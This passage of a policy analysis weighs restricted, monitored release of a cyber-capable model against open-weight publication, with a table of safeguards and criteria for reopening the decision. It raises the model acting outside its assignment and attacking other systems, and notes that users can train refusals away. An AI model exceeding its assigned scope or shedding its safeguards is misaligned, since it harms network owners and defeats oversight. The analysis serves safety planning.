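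Patch the Planet, which OpenAI runs with the security firm Trail of Bits, applies similar checks to other open-source projects. OpenAI says the process removes duplicates and likely false alarms before engineers confirm the strongest candidates by hand. It has produced 1,885 findings and 661 patches across 65 projects. Maintainers have accepted 458 of the patches, equal to about a quarter of the number of findings. Some of the other findings will prove mistaken or trivial, but the figures suggest that finding flaws is still the quickest part of the job.

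Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, wrote on 8 November that fixes were coming in faster than new reports, which "sounds lovely if true". But Linux has many paid developers, and a company sends it patches along with its reports. A small library with one maintainer might get reports from a dozen AI users without any patches.

Suppose attackers get an equally good model four months after defenders do, and once a patch is released, owners patch half the remaining vulnerable systems every 43 days. About 14% of systems are still vulnerable when the attackers catch up if the patch comes out on the first day, compared with 62% if the maintainer needs three months to write and test it. A developer that wants to give defenders a head start should therefore spend money on maintainers' time as well as on searching for flaws.

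### An open-weight model of equal ability

In July 2026, AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber ability. If that gap holds, a model as capable as GPT-6 Cyber will become available for anyone to download between March and June 2027. The period starts in January if it is counted from the release of Astra, which is about as skilled. The estimate could be wrong in either direction, since the gap may change and a general model can improve with further training on exploits, but it is still close enough to plan for.

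| Safeguard | GPT-6 Cyber | Equal open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting of users | Before access | None |
| Account security | Required | Irrelevant, as there is no account |
| Monitoring and closing accounts | By OpenAI | None, unless a hosting company does it |
| Refusals and training to stay in scope | Users cannot retrain the model | Users can train them away |
| Protection of the weights | Isolation and encryption | None, since anyone may copy them |
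| Withdrawal after a mistake | Possible | Impossible for existing copies |
| Patches, mitigations and detection | Defenders' responsibility | Defenders' responsibility |

Publishing the weights would change three of the four actors. Approved users and account thieves would become part of one group, everyone with suitable hardware, and there would be no reason to steal the weights. The model acting outside its assignment would remain a danger, and OpenAI could no longer detect it. OpenAI's most useful remaining decision would come before publication, when it could warn vendors, give them time to patch, or keep the weights private.

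Attackers would also gain privacy. A gang could make a thousand failed attempts on its own machines without leaving a record for any company to examine. It would still have to pay for computing, and many criminals could not afford a search on the scale of the kernel study. But the gang does not need to search, because each of the kernel patches shows where to find a flaw. Cybernews quotes OpenAI's expectation that "even less capable models may be able to develop exploits once disclosed".

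The same release would help some defenders. A researcher whom OpenAI turned down could work without asking for access, and a hospital could examine its own software without sending the code to an outside company. Some researchers told TechCrunch that the limits on Daybreak Blue already put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed. They have a point even while the open models are weaker, because a weaker model that writes the exploit is more useful than a stronger one that refuses. Their complaint is a good argument for widening vetted access, but a weaker one for publishing the weights, because that would also help every attacker.

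Once an equally capable model is public, defenders can rely only on their own measures. After the Zero Energy test, Haigh advised fixing vulnerabilities within hours rather than days, taking unneeded services off the internet, and disconnecting old systems that nobody can patch or monitor. He conceded that none of this advice was new, and noted that the simulated network may have been more secure than many real ones.

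### What should reopen the decision

For now, a restricted release with close monitoring is the better choice. No published result measures how quickly GPT-6 Cyber turns a fresh patch into a reliable exploit, but the kernel study took ten days to work through hundreds of flaws together, so a gang with the model would almost certainly have a working exploit well within the 43 days that owners typically take to patch. Withholding the model altogether would leave flaws such as the 81 in Firefox for somebody else to find. The case for restriction may not hold for long, though, and some of the warning signs are easy to specify.

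The clearest reason to reconsider the restriction would be an open-weight model that matches GPT-6 Cyber on new vulnerabilities with mitigations on, since the restriction would then have little purpose. OpenAI or AISI could run the same private tests on each strong open model when it is released. Either way, they should review the restriction in January 2027, the earliest that open models could close the gap with GPT-6 Cyber.

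GPT-6 Cyber would need tighter limits if it succeeded against a fully hardened target or on any of FrontierCyber's 15 hardest challenges. It would also need them if it reproduced the Zero Energy result from outside the network with defenders watching. AISI's results for the two Astra models are already reason enough to test whether it can do this.

OpenAI should review its vetting rules after even one confirmed attack through a Daybreak Red account, however small the damage, because the attack would show which check failed. It should pause the expansion to new customers until it has identified that check. If someone stole the weights or distilled a copy with similar scores, closing accounts would achieve nothing. OpenAI would urgently need to warn vendors and send every unreported finding to the people who can fix it.

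Any real attack by the model on a system outside its assignment should outweigh thousands of clean tests, particularly if it happens on a customer's network.

The last thing to watch is the number of confirmed flaws without a patch. If it keeps growing from month to month, the model is finding flaws faster than anyone is fixing them, which leaves more for attackers to find or steal. OpenAI should then slow its searches, or put more of the money into repairs, until the number starts to fall.
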